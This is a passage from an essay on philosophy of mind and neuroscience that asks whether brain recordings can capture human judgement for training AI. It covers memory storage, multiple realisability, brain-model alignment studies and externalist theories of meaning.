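Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists, 33 of them specialists in memory traces and the rest drawn from a computational neuroscience conference. Of the 312, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes to the connections between neurons and the strength of those connections, rather than molecular details.

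They agreed less about whether anyone could read such memories. Only 45.6% thought it possible in principle to extract a specific memory from a static snapshot of a whole brain, even one that included every molecule, and 32.1% disagreed. Asked what else might be necessary, respondents most often named recordings of changing neural activity (46.5%). The median respondent gave a 41% chance that a perfectly preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some memories, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%.

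Only 12% of the specialists and 7% of the others responded to the survey, and a vote cannot establish how memory works. The survey does show that "the synapses store it" is a less precise answer than it sounds. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues mention a finding that dendritic spines on hippocampal neurons disappear in the cold and reappear in the same places on rewarming. If so, something other than the spines must preserve information about where they belong. Biologists know which units of DNA specify the parts of a protein, but neuroscientists do not agree on the equivalent unit of memory. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) likewise found strong support for synaptic storage but no conclusive proof.

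The claim that human intelligence is a function of brain activity fails whichever structure turns out to store knowledge. A protein inside a neuron, or a change in how readily the neuron fires, would also be distinct from the neuron's activity.

### What experts know and cannot say

Expertise changes both the structure and the activity of the brain. London taxi drivers have to memorise the layout of some 25,000 streets to qualify, which usually takes three or four years. Katherine Woollett and Eleanor Maguire scanned 79 trainees at the start and many of them again after the examinations. The back part of the hippocampus had grown in the 39 who qualified, but not in those who failed or in people who had never trained. Because the groups looked alike at the start, the training probably caused the growth.

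But nobody could work out a route to Paddington from the size of the enlarged hippocampus. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues cite total hippocampal volume as an example of a feature that is probably too coarse to hold memories and is more a side effect of whatever does hold them. A scan can therefore show that someone has learned a great deal without showing what they learned.

Studies of activity have a similar limit. Marie Amalric and Stanislas Dehaene scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 other academics as they judged whether spoken statements were true, false or meaningless. Advanced mathematical statements activated a network of parietal, temporal and frontal areas, largely separate from the brain's language areas, in the mathematicians but not in the others. The recordings showed where and when the mathematicians' brains were working, but did not contain the theorems they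 knew but had no reason to think about in the scanner.

Experts often cannot explain what they do. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a friend's face from thousands but struggle to say how. Because this tacit knowledge may be impossible to put in a textbook, brain recordings might still seem the right tool for studying it.

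Polanyi's point, though, is about what people can put into words. A radiologist who cannot explain why a shadow on a scan worries her can still say that it does. An AI model trained on thousands of images and her verdicts on them can pick up some of her tacit knowledge without any explanation. Brain data therefore have to improve on her verdicts as training data, which is much harder than improving on her written rules.

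### The radiologist's next image

Suppose researchers scan a radiologist's brain while she reads 200 chest images and calls each one normal or abnormal. Her verdicts carry at most one bit each, or 200 bits in all. If the recordings also reliably revealed which of four levels of confidence she had, each image would yield up to three bits, or 600 in all. The recordings might show, for instance, that she was unsure when she called image 57 normal. A model could learn from that, but she could also report her confidence by pressing one of four buttons.

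Suppose that image 201 contains a subtle sign of a disease that affects one patient in 500. If the first 200 images were a random sample, the chance that none of them contained the sign is 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 67%. A radiologist who would recognise the sign and one who would miss it could then have given the same 200 verdicts, perhaps with much the same brain activity. Like the two model neurons above, they would differ only in their response to an input they had not yet received.

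They might not match perfectly. Someone who knows the sign may check for it every time, and the check could leave a faint trace in her brain activity. It would probably also appear in her eye movements, which are cheaper to record.

The researchers could instead fill the set with rare diseases. But to choose the cases, they would need some idea of what she knows, and she cannot list all of it because much of it is tacit. They could avoid this problem by using unusual cases in which later tests had confirmed the diagnosis. Her ordinary verdicts on those cases would show whether she recognised the disease, so brain recordings would be worthwhile only if they added information that her verdicts did not provide.

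Tacit knowledge is therefore a limited argument for using brain data. It gives researchers a reason to observe experts at work rather than rely on what they write, and brain recordings may provide more information about each case. But the recordings cover only cases the expert has seen, so a model trained on them still has to generalise to other cases, just as it does when it learns from behaviour.

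### Copying the structure instead

If knowledge lies mostly in structure, copying the structure would be the most direct way to capture it. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues define a whole-brain emulation as a digital brain that reproduces the original's internal causes so closely that their responses are indistinguishable. In outline, researchers would preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace every neuron and synapse. They would then give each simulated neuron rules for when to fire, and run the simulation.

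Nobody would need to work out what any pattern of activity means. A decoder has to learn that a certain pattern goes with "abnormal", whereas an emulated radiologist would just look at image 201 and answer. This also avoids the problem of cases that never came up, since the copied structure would include her dispositions towards them. (Whether a complete copy would settle what she values is another matter.)

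A simulation of the fruit fly brain published in 2024 covers more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synaptic connections, which researchers had mapped from electron microscope images. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge and fires if it reaches a threshold. When the researchers activated the sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted many of the cells involved in starting to feed. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues point out that this only partly reproduces an instinct. The result is not evidence that the simulation retained anything the individual fly had learned.

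The nematode worm *C. elegans* gives reason for caution about how soon brains can be emulated. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. Yet the median respondent in the survey expected the first successful emulation of a worm around 2045, followed by a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125. A map of connections does not by itself give the strength of each synapse or the electrical behaviour of each cell.

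Recordings of brain activity could help fill these gaps. In the survey, the median estimate of the chance that an emulation could reproduce an animal's long-term memory was 40% if researchers had a preserved brain and only general data about the species, and 62% if they also had detailed recordings from that animal's own brain cells. Mineault and colleagues include detailed brain simulation among their routes to safer AI, but expect it to take many years and to use computing power very inefficiently.

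A more extravagant idea is to run gradient descent on the human brain. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, slightly adjusts every connection in a network to reduce the network's error. The proposal is partly a joke, and its simplest version calls for a hundred human brains in a vat. A more technical version would copy a brain into an emulation, improve the emulation by gradient descent, and write the changes back into the living brain. The proposers hope to avoid having to translate human goals into an AI's unfamiliar concepts, because the system would start out human.

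The plan assumes an interface that can read and rewrite the fine structure of a brain. Its proposers call this interface "magic" and concede that building one might require superintelligence. A variant with less ambitious technology would learn to predict brain activity from recordings, but it again faces the problem of inputs the recorded brain never received. Both versions also need a measure of error, and suggestions include playing video games, predicting signals from the environment and having the brains predict one another. None of these rewards good judgement, so training could make the brains better at prediction while damaging the human qualities that were the reason for using them.

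## Multiple realisability: one mental state, many physical forms

Multiple realisability is the thesis that the same mental state can exist in physically different forms. A human, an octopus and perhaps a machine could all be in pain, even if their insides had nothing physical in common. Philosophers say that the physical state in each of them "realises" the pain. Anyone who hopes to run a copy of a human brain on a computer makes a narrower assumption, that thinking does not require neurons.

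Multiple realisability raises two problems for training AI on brain data. If good judgement can exist without anything like a human brain, developers may not need brain data to build AI that has it. And if people's brains realise the same judgement differently, recordings from one person may be of little use for interpreting another's.

### The argument of Putnam and Fodor

Hilary Putnam introduced the argument in 1967 to attack the identity theory. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

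1. Some kinds of mental state occur, or could occur, in creatures whose physical states are of different kinds.
2. If a kind of mental state were identical to one kind of physical state, every creature in that mental state would have to be in that kind of physical state.
3. So some kinds of mental state are not identical to any one kind of physical state.

In *The nature of mental states* (1967, reprinted 1975), Putnam uses animals to support the first premise. An identity theorist has to find a physical-chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses are all in whenever they feel pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. Putnam admits that such a state might exist, because octopuses and mammals evolved almost identical eyes from different kinds of cells, and evolution might also have reached the same physical state for pain. But the identity theory covers every mental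 state, so it would be refuted by a single one, perhaps hunger, that takes different physical forms in mammals and octopuses. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that researchers could find one.

Putnam proposed instead that pain is a functional state. A description of an organism's functional organisation lists its internal states and, for each combination of state and sensory input, the probability of every next state and movement. Two creatures with the same list have the same functional organisation, whatever they are made of. He expected different species to share rough versions of such lists because people identify hunger and thirst by behaviour. Nobody would call an animal thirsty unless it tended to look for water and stopped once it had drunk enough. The way people use the word "thirsty" therefore guarantees some of the shared organisation, which makes it less impressive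 as a discovery.

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to economics and other sciences. According to Gresham's law, roughly, people spend bad money and hold on to good money. The law applies to monetary exchanges, which people can make with strings of wampum, dollar bills or a signature on a cheque. Each exchange is a physical event, but a physicist who tried to define "monetary exchange" would end up with a long list of events that have nothing physical in common. No law of physics covers just those events. Fodor suspected that psychology is similar, because nervous systems may achieve the same psychological end in many neurological ways.

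Fodor rejects the view that every kind of event with its own scientific laws is also a physical kind. For example, two people who believe that it is raining might be in different kinds of brain state. His argument does not challenge the weaker view, which he calls token physicalism, that every individual event is a physical event.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives an example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, takes out a phone and dials 9, then 1. Anyone who knows what the pedestrian saw and what the emergency number is can predict that the next digit will be 1. An observer who tracked only the activity of neurons and muscles would need a separate explanation for each way of learning the number and each way of noticing a crash, and would miss the simple pattern that connects them.

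### Kim's dilemma

David Lewis replied to Putnam in 1969 that a mental state can be identical to a particular physical state within one species without being identical to it in every species. "The winning lottery number is 03" and "the winning lottery number is 61" are compatible if one is about this week and the other is about last week. Likewise, pain could be one physical state in humans and a different one in octopuses.

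Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, grants that mental states may have many physical forms but thinks this is a problem for psychology. He compares pain to jade, which is a name for two minerals with different structures, jadeite and nephrite. If geologists examined millions of pieces of jade, found that all of them were green, and then discovered that every piece was jadeite, they would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite. Jade is not a proper scientific kind, because people cannot generalise from the samples they have seen to the ones they have not.

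Findings about pain in humans might not apply to every creature that feels pain. If sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious, that is because of how human brains are wired. We should not expect the same of Martians with completely different brains, even if they also feel pain.

This leaves Fodor with a dilemma. Suppose that pain always consists of one of three physical states, one in humans, one in reptiles and one in Martians. If that list is too mixed to appear in scientific laws, then pain is also too mixed, because pain occurs exactly when something on the list occurs. There could then be a science of human pain and a science of reptile pain, but no science of pain in general. If the list is not too mixed, Fodor loses his reason for denying that pain is identical to it.

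McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, is among those who reject Kim's conclusion that such kinds have no place in science. Temperature suggests one reason to reject it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, temperature in a gas is the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but it is something different in a solid, and even a vacuum can have a temperature. Yet heat flows from hotter things to colder ones whatever they are made of. But the philosopher Colin Klein points out that few discoveries about brittle steel apply to brittle glass. Researchers would have to find out whether discoveries about pain, doubt or disapproval in one physical form apply to others, as with temperature, or mostly don't, as with brittleness.

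Kim thinks that psychology can still reduce to neuroscience locally, one type of brain at a time. One objection is that people's brains differ, and that each brain changes with age and injury. Kim replies that neuroscientists could hardly make progress if human brains varied enormously. Even if they did, he says, each person's psychology would still depend on that person's brain, though it might not be worth studying. Variation between brains is a serious practical risk for brain-trained AI, because a decoder trained on one type of brain may not work on another, just as findings about jadeite may not hold for nephrite, the other mineral called jade.

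### How different is different enough?

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that the examples of multiple realisability depend on describing mental states in less detail than brains. Philosophers count human hunger and octopus hunger as the same state because both lead to eating, but count two brains as different because of small anatomical differences. The hungers also differ when described in more detail, since humans crave foods that octopuses do not, and the brains have a good deal in common when described in less. Bechtel and Mundale also point out that neuroscientists learned much of what they know about human vision from monkeys, which would have been a strange approach if every species saw by a different mechanism.

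Lawrence Shapiro, who is himself sceptical of multiple realisability, thinks this evidence is poorly chosen. Humans and monkeys inherited their visual areas from a common ancestor, so we should expect those areas to be similar. A better test would compare brains that differ but do similar things. Carrie Figdor adds that neuroscientists already use the word "degeneracy" when different structures perform the same function. In imaging studies, different areas often become active in different people during the same task, or in one person on different attempts.

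In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Shapiro set a stricter test, which requires two cases to be "differently the same". A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are not two realisations of a corkscrew, because the choice of metal makes no difference to how they pull a cork. For a mental state to have two realisations, psychologists must class the two cases as the same and neuroscientists must class them as different. The physical differences must also be among the features that produce the shared function, and must be greater than any differences psychologists recognise between the two cases.

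They apply the test to an experiment on ferrets. Researchers redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of developing ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the animals could still see. But they saw noticeably worse than ordinary ferrets, and Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, reports that their auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. On this test, the ferrets don't count as a case of multiple realisation, because the function was not quite the same and the structure was only partly different.

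Polger and Shapiro conclude that multiple realisation exists but is rarer than philosophers assume. However, their test for it is hard to apply. In 2012 they denied that camera eyes, such as those of humans, and the compound eyes of insects are a genuine case of multiple realisation. They argued that the two kinds of eye do the same thing in the same way when described coarsely, but do different things when described finely, because they respond to different ranges of light. In 2016 they accepted the same pair as a genuine case. Mazviita Chirimuuta objects that the requirement about the size of the differences would probably exclude many examples of biological robustness, in which an organism maintains a function even when the parts that perform it change.

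### People with unusual brains

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy. Dorit Kliemann, Ralph Adolphs and colleagues scanned six adults who had this operation as children and had good language skills. In a 2019 paper, they reported that the remaining hemisphere contained the usual networks of brain regions, but with stronger connections between networks than in other people.

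Michael Granovetter, Marlene Behrmann and colleagues (2022) tested how well patients with only one brain hemisphere recognise words, which usually depends more on the left hemisphere, and faces, which usually depends more on the right. The patients averaged over 80% correct on both tasks, whichever hemisphere they had kept, but did worse than people with two hemispheres.

A sceptic could object, as Polger and Shapiro do about the ferrets, that these patients' function is slightly impaired and so is not the same. Comparing the two groups of patients with each other largely avoids this objection, because their scores did not differ. A patient with only a left hemisphere and a patient with only a right one can both read "house" and know what it means, and it would be odd to deny that they are in the same mental state. It is less clear that they read by different mechanisms, because the right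 hemisphere might have grown a mirror image of the circuit that other people have on the left.

Greta Tuckute, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues (2022) studied a woman, EG, who grew up without a left temporal lobe, probably because of a stroke in early life. That lobe usually contains much of the language network, yet her language is normal. The researchers found a language network in her right hemisphere that resembled the one most people have on the left. Her intact left frontal lobe responded to other difficult tasks, but not to language.

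EG can explain what a sentence means, answer questions about it and say whether it is ambiguous. We judge whether other people understand a sentence on the same evidence, so there is good reason to think that EG shares their mental state as well as their test scores. As with the surgical patients, her network may be in a different place but work the same way. But a difference in location is enough to make a decoder fail. One trained on activity in other people's left temporal lobes would have nothing to decode in EG's brain.

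### Circuits that vary and codes that drift

Clearer evidence of different mechanisms comes from crabs and lobsters, in which a small group of neurons drives a rhythmic movement of the stomach. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, varying the strengths of the synapses and the electrical properties of the cells. About 450,000 versions, or 2%, produced a rhythm within the range that biologists had measured in real animals. Some versions with very different settings produced almost indistinguishable rhythms.

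This can happen because a change in one setting can make up for a change in another. For instance, if a rhythm depended only on the product of two quantities, 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 would produce the same result. Ken Aizawa calls this realisation by "compensatory differences" and argues that it answers the sceptics, because the shared property can be exactly the same rather than roughly similar.

The simulations seem to pass most of Polger and Shapiro's test. The settings produce the rhythm and vary far more than it does. But the simulations share only a stomach rhythm, which is not a mental state. Also, when Marder's laboratory warmed the circuits of real crabs beyond their normal range, the rhythms broke down in different ways in different animals. Circuits that look equivalent in ordinary conditions can therefore have different dispositions, like the two model neurons that fired identically until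 the second signal arrived alone.

Even within one brain, the activity that goes with a perception can change. Carl Schoonover, Andrew Fink and colleagues (2021) recorded from neurons in the part of the mouse brain that processes smell. On any given day, the activity was enough to tell one odour from another, but a simple decoder trained on the first day's recordings performed close to chance 32 days later. Neuroscientists call this change representational drift. The experiment shows that the activity still carried information about the odour after the old decoder had stopped working. It doesn't establish whether the mice's experience of the smell stayed the same, because mice can't report what they experience.

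Drift may be less severe in patterns shared across many neurons. Juan Gallego and colleagues (2020) recorded from movement-related areas in monkeys' brains for up to two years. The recorded neurons kept changing, but after the researchers aligned the data mathematically, a few shared patterns remained stable while the monkeys made the same movements. A decoder of human judgement might therefore keep working if it relied on such patterns, or if researchers recalibrated it regularly. Otherwise it could fail on the same rater a month later, even if the rater's views had not changed.

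### Crows, bees and people

Most of the mammalian cerebral cortex has six layers. Birds have no such cortex, yet some crows make tools. Helen Ditz and Andreas Nieder (2015) trained crows to compare the number of dots in two displays and found neurons that each responded most strongly to a particular number, much as neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex do.

Crows and monkeys also make similar mistakes, confusing 4 with 5 more often than 1 with 2. Similar mistakes are better evidence of a shared mental process than similar successes are, because different processes can produce the same right answer. But they do not show that a crow's grasp of "four" is the same mental state as a person's, since people can also use the number to count, pay and do algebra.

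The same findings make it less obvious that crows and monkeys represent number in physically different ways. Their brain anatomy differs, but their neurons code number similarly. Martin Stacho and colleagues (2020) found that nerve fibres in parts of the bird forebrain form a pattern of columns and layers that resembles mammalian cortex. Bechtel and Mundale could reasonably say that, if described coarsely enough, the crow and the monkey have the same kind of circuit.

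Memory raises the same problem. Polger notes that humans remember with the help of the hippocampus, while bees use structures called mushroom bodies. John Bickle argues that the difference disappears at a smaller scale, because fruit flies, sea slugs and mice all use the same chain of signalling molecules to turn short-term memories into lasting ones. Aizawa replies that the proteins in that chain vary between species. There is no neutral answer to how different two brains are, because it depends on whether we compare their anatomy, signalling or proteins.

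### A proof without a brain

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI system, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

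Claude can prove difficult theorems, although it has none of the brain areas that become active when professional mathematicians think about advanced mathematics. Much of what it takes to find a proof can therefore exist without those areas. At least for this ability, critics of multiple realisability can no longer object, as they used to, that artificial minds are only imaginary examples.

However, only the result is certainly the same. The check in Lean shows that the proof is correct, whatever produced it, but not whether Claude understood it as a mathematician would. A functionalist would want to know what else Claude can do with the ideas, such as explain them, apply them elsewhere and notice when they fail. Even those abilities would not satisfy someone who thinks that understanding requires conscious experience. Claude also had human help. It had learned from human mathematical writing,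 and Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

The example also suggests that models don't need brain data, at least in mathematics. According to Donoso, developers were not yet training such models on brain recordings in April 2026, so this level of skill presumably came from other sources. But success in mathematics is weak evidence that models can learn equally well to judge whether a reply is kind or fair, because a computer can't check those judgements as it can check a proof.

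### What follows for decoding judgements

These cases are all consistent with the dependence claim, which allows one mental state to correspond to many physical states. For example, EG and her neighbour may understand the same sentence with different brain states.

We cannot infer a brain state from a judgement. Donoso might welcome this, because it means brain activity (B) contains details that a person's actions (A) do not reveal. But some of those details may be like the settings of the crab's circuit, which can vary a great deal without affecting the rhythm. A model trained to reproduce everything in the recordings could use much of its capacity on differences unrelated to judgement.

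A mapping learned on one brain also may not hold for another. In one rater, strong activity in a patch of cortex might accompany a judgement of "unfair". In a second rater, the same patch might respond to long sentences, while activity in a different patch accompanies "unfair". A decoder trained on the first rater would misread the second. This is compatible with dependence, because the raters' complete brain states differ even when the patch looks equally active in both.

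Experiments must determine whether a mapping transfers from one person to another. It helps that most people have their language network on the left side of the brain. Researchers can also show two people the same material and learn how one person's brain patterns correspond to the other's. But a decoder that works well on average could still fail for people with unusual brains, and a developer who reported only the average would not notice.

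### Whether AI models and brains converge

If different systems tend to arrive at the same solution to a problem, mental states may have fewer realisations than Putnam imagined. In *Alignment between Brains and AI*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared 630 AI models with fMRI recordings of people looking at photographs. The 594 vision models processed the photographs, while the 36 language models read captions describing them. The researchers then measured whether scenes that produced similar brain activity also produced similar activity inside each model. This match is called "brain alignment", and it does not measure whether a model shares human values.

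Better models tended to be more brain-like. Alignment correlated with language models' scores on a set of standard tests at 0.89, where 1 would be perfect, and with vision models' accuracy at classifying images at 0.53. In the language models the researchers tracked during training, alignment stopped rising after about 10% of the training text, when test accuracy was only about half its maximum. Shen and colleagues suggest that brain-like representations may be a stepping stone to good performance.

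Performance can correlate with alignment even if the best models are not very similar to brains. The highest alignment score was about 0.22 for language models and 0.09 for vision models, where 1 is a perfect match. Noise in fMRI lowers these scores, so they don't prove that models and brains have little in common. The early rise in alignment is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a model might learn which things tend to appear together before it learns to answer test questions, without the first causing the second.

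Other studies disagree about what drives alignment. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies and found overall support for convergence, with important exceptions. Larger models represent each word with more numbers, which makes them easier to fit to brain data. When Lin and colleagues controlled for this by comparing trained language models with untrained ones of the same design and size, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Size cannot fully explain Shen and colleagues' results, because alignment also rose during training in models of fixed size. But Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words was already almost as brain-like as models trained on billions, so further improvement in predicting text did not bring further alignment.

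Part of the disagreement is about how to measure similarity. Most studies in the review use regression to find the weighted combination of a model's internal values that best predicts the brain data. Others use representational similarity analysis, which tests whether the same pairs of items are close together or far apart in the model and the brain. The two methods can give opposite answers.

A model and a brain could hold the same information about four pictures (a bright dog, a dark dog, a bright car and a dark car) but differ in how prominent each part of it is. In this example, the model has one value that is 10 for dogs and 0 for cars, and another that is 1 for bright pictures and 0 for dark ones. In the brain, the dog signal is 1 or 0 and the brightness signal is 10 or 0. Regression can rescale the model's values to predict the brain's signals perfectly. But the two dogs are close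 together in the model, while the two bright pictures are close together in the brain, and the correlation between the model's distances and the brain's is about −0.5. The model is brain-like if it only has to contain the same information, but not if that information must also be equally prominent.

In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should be as similar to a brain as one brain is to another. Models already reach about 90% of the similarity found between animals in a part of the macaque visual system involved in recognising objects, but they fall far short in a region of the primate frontal cortex.

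Convergence would make it more plausible that a mapping learned from some brains applies to others, and perhaps to models. But if models become more brain-like simply by getting better at their tasks, developers have less reason to pay for brain recordings to train them on.

### The same behaviour from a different process

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation without thinking. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. Nobody could build it, because with 1,000 sensible options at each of 20 turns, there would be 10⁶⁰ conversations to store, several billion for every atom in the Earth. Block thought such a machine would be no more intelligent than a toaster, even though its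 conversation could be as good as a person's.

Block's machine gives us a reason to examine a system's internal processing as well as its behaviour, which supports using brain data. A more realistic case is a reward model that favours longer replies but gives the same ratings as people because the fairer replies in its training examples also happened to be longer. Its ratings would match people's until someone showed it a long, unfair reply. A model that had also learned to resemble the raters' internal processing might avoid this mistake, provided the recordings captured the processing involved in judging fairness.

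Feather and colleagues want researchers to test for such differences. The original Turing test asks whether a machine's behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's. Their NeuroAI Turing Test adds a requirement about internal activity:

1. Researchers choose a measure of difference and apply it to every pair of brains in a study.
2. They apply the same measure to the model and each brain.
3. The model passes if a statistical test cannot tell the two sets of differences apart and the model is not systematically further from the brains than they are from one another.

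The standard allows for variation between people's brains, but it has two weaknesses. With only a few brains, a statistical test may miss a large difference, so a model could pass because the study was small. The more the brains differ from one another, the easier it also is for a model to pass.

A model that fails the test may still judge well. EG's brain might look unusual by the same measure, yet she understands language well. A developer could still use a failure as a reason to look for replies on which the model and people disagree, such as long, unfair ones, and to ask people about those directly.

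## Whether meaning depends on things outside the brain

EG and her neighbour probably understand a sentence in the same way even though their brains differ. The opposite case, in which two people with matching brains had different thoughts, would disprove the brain-only claim that the brain alone fixes what a person thinks. The two women who each think "the mayor is honest" about different mayors seem to be such a case. A defender of the claim could answer that "the mayor" works like "here" or "today", words that everyone expects to refer to different things depending on where and when they are used. That answer is harder to give for general words such as "water" and "arthritis". Two thought experiments from the 1970s suggest that what people mean by these words depends partly on their surroundings. Philosophers call this view externalism and its opponents internalists.

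### Water on Twin Earth

A word's extension is the set of things it is true of, so the extension of "rabbit" is all the rabbits. Philosophers had traditionally assumed that understanding a word is a matter of being in a certain psychological state, and that a word's meaning settles its extension. If both assumptions were correct, two speakers in the same psychological state could not use one word for different things. Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, describes two speakers who do:

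1. Twin Earth is a planet almost exactly like Earth, and its people even speak English. But the liquid in its lakes and rain is not H₂O. It has a long chemical formula, abbreviated to XYZ, and it tastes like water and quenches thirst. People there call it "water".
2. In 1750, before chemists on either planet can tell the two liquids apart, a man called Oscar lives on Earth. His counterpart on Twin Earth has exactly the same feelings, thoughts and inner monologue.
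3. Oscar's word "water" is true of H₂O, and his counterpart's is true of XYZ.
4. The extension of "water" is therefore "not a function of the psychological state of the speaker by itself".

The third step is the most open to question. Perhaps in 1750 "water" applied to any clear, drinkable liquid, which would include both H₂O and XYZ. Putnam replies that someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" means to name whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass. Finding out what counts as the same liquid may take any amount of research. On this view, an Earth traveller in 1750 who called XYZ "water" would have been mistaken, though nobody could have shown this for about another fifty years.

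Oscar's counterpart cannot be an exact duplicate, because human bodies are mostly water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* points out this flaw and notes that Putnam's other examples avoid it. In one, Twin Earth's pots and pans are made of molybdenum, which people there call "aluminum". A metallurgist on either planet could easily tell the metals apart, but Oscar and his counterpart could not. In another example, which needs no second planet, Putnam says he cannot tell an elm from a beech and has exactly the same concept of both. Yet when he says "elm" he means elms, because he speaks the same language as people who can tell the difference.

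Putnam was writing about words, but Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge soon extended the argument to thoughts. If Oscar's counterpart has never come across water or heard anyone talk about it, it is hard to see how he could believe that water is wet, and his belief is instead about XYZ.

### Arthritis in the thigh

*Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) gives an example in which the two situations have the same chemistry but differ in how a community uses a word.

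A man has had arthritis for years and believes many true things about it, such as that it stiffens the joints. He tells his doctor he fears it has spread to his thigh. The doctor says this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

Next, Burge imagines that the man has lived a physically identical life up to the moment he tells the doctor about his fear. He has the same diseases, hears the same sounds and feels the same pains. But in this version, doctors and dictionaries use "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments, including some that affect the thigh.

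Finally, Burge argues that in the second version the man's belief must be about the wider group of ailments. Nobody around him uses "arthritis" to mean arthritis, and he has no other word for it, so it is hard to see how he could have picked up the concept. His belief in the second version may well be true, whereas his belief in the first was false. Since his thigh is in the same condition both times, they cannot be the same belief.

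The two versions of the man have the same physical history throughout their lives. Donoso's B, all of his brain activity since birth, would therefore be identical in both communities, and so would a complete map of his synapses.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, Burge thought his argument would work as well with colour adjectives, action verbs, abstract nouns and words for social roles as it does with medical terms. The argument requires only a word that someone partly understands and uses as their community does.

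### Whether only the description differs

Externalism is the more popular position among philosophers, but internalists have several replies. One is that the patient never had the concept of arthritis. Gabriel Segal finds it odd to say that someone has the concept if they don't know that arthritis affects only joints. On this view, the patient has a different concept, which philosophers call "tharthritis" and which also covers ailments of the thigh. He has the same concept in both communities, and his belief is either true in both or false in both.

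The patient's reaction to his doctor counts against the view that he meant tharthritis. If he had, he could have answered that he was right and that the two of them were using a word differently. Instead he gives up his belief. This isn't decisive, since he might be admitting only that he chose the wrong word. Burge also grants that someone who half understands a notion has another notion that roughly captures what they do understand. Critics then ask why the patient needs both notions.

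Another reply is that the patient's state of mind is the same in both communities and only the correct way to describe it differs. A man becomes an uncle when his sister has a baby in another city, even if nothing changes in him. Seymour (1992), in *Les expériences de Burge et les contenus de pensée*, follows the philosopher Brian Loar in taking a position of this kind, arguing that the arthritis case affects how people report one another's beliefs but not the contents that cognitive psychologists study. This seems right for psychologists who want to predict what the patient will say next, because he would say the same thing in either community. It is less helpful to anyone who relies on what he says, because they need to know which claim he is making to check whether it is true.

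The compromise position is that thoughts have two kinds of content. Broad content depends on the surroundings, and narrow content is whatever exact duplicates must share. Jerry Fodor argued in 1987 that psychology needs narrow content. He reasoned that beliefs cause actions, and that a thing's power to cause effects depends on what it is like inside. Oscar and his counterpart are alike inside, so their beliefs must share some kind of content. Burge answered that scientists often classify things by their normal surroundings. For example, a heart and an organ that pumps waste would be different organs even if a surgeon could swap them.

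Fodor also proposed an account of what narrow content is. It is a rule that gives a broad content for each set of surroundings:

| Surroundings | What "water" applies to |
|---|---|
| Earth | H₂O |
| Twin Earth | XYZ |

Oscar's brain and his counterpart's each determine the whole table, but their surroundings determine which row applies. If N is the narrow content, s the surroundings and C the broad content, then N depends on the brain alone and C = N(s). Someone who knew everything about Oscar's brain would know N but could not work out C without s. This compromise therefore has the same practical result as externalism for a developer who wants to know what a person's judgement is about. Only internalists who deny that broad content exists can do without s.

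All these arguments rely on people's intuitions about strange cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that experimental philosophers who tested such cases got different answers from different people. This disagreement is a good reason to be unsure what "water" meant in 1750, but it matters less for words that a law or professional code has defined.

### Two reviewers and the word "consent"

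Two reviewers in different countries check a chatbot's summaries of medical research. One summary says that the patients "consented to the use of their records". The patients had received a form with the box already ticked, and they left it ticked. In the first reviewer's country, "consent" covers only a deliberate yes, while in the second's it also covers a failure to object.

Neither reviewer has read the rules. Both picked up the word in conversation, assume leaving the box ticked is enough, and would accept an official definition if shown one. Suppose their brains respond identically to the summary.

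| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Brain response to "consented" | the same | the same |
| Button the reviewer presses | accurate | accurate |
| What "consent" covers | a deliberate yes | a yes, or a failure to object |
| Whether the summary is true | no | yes |

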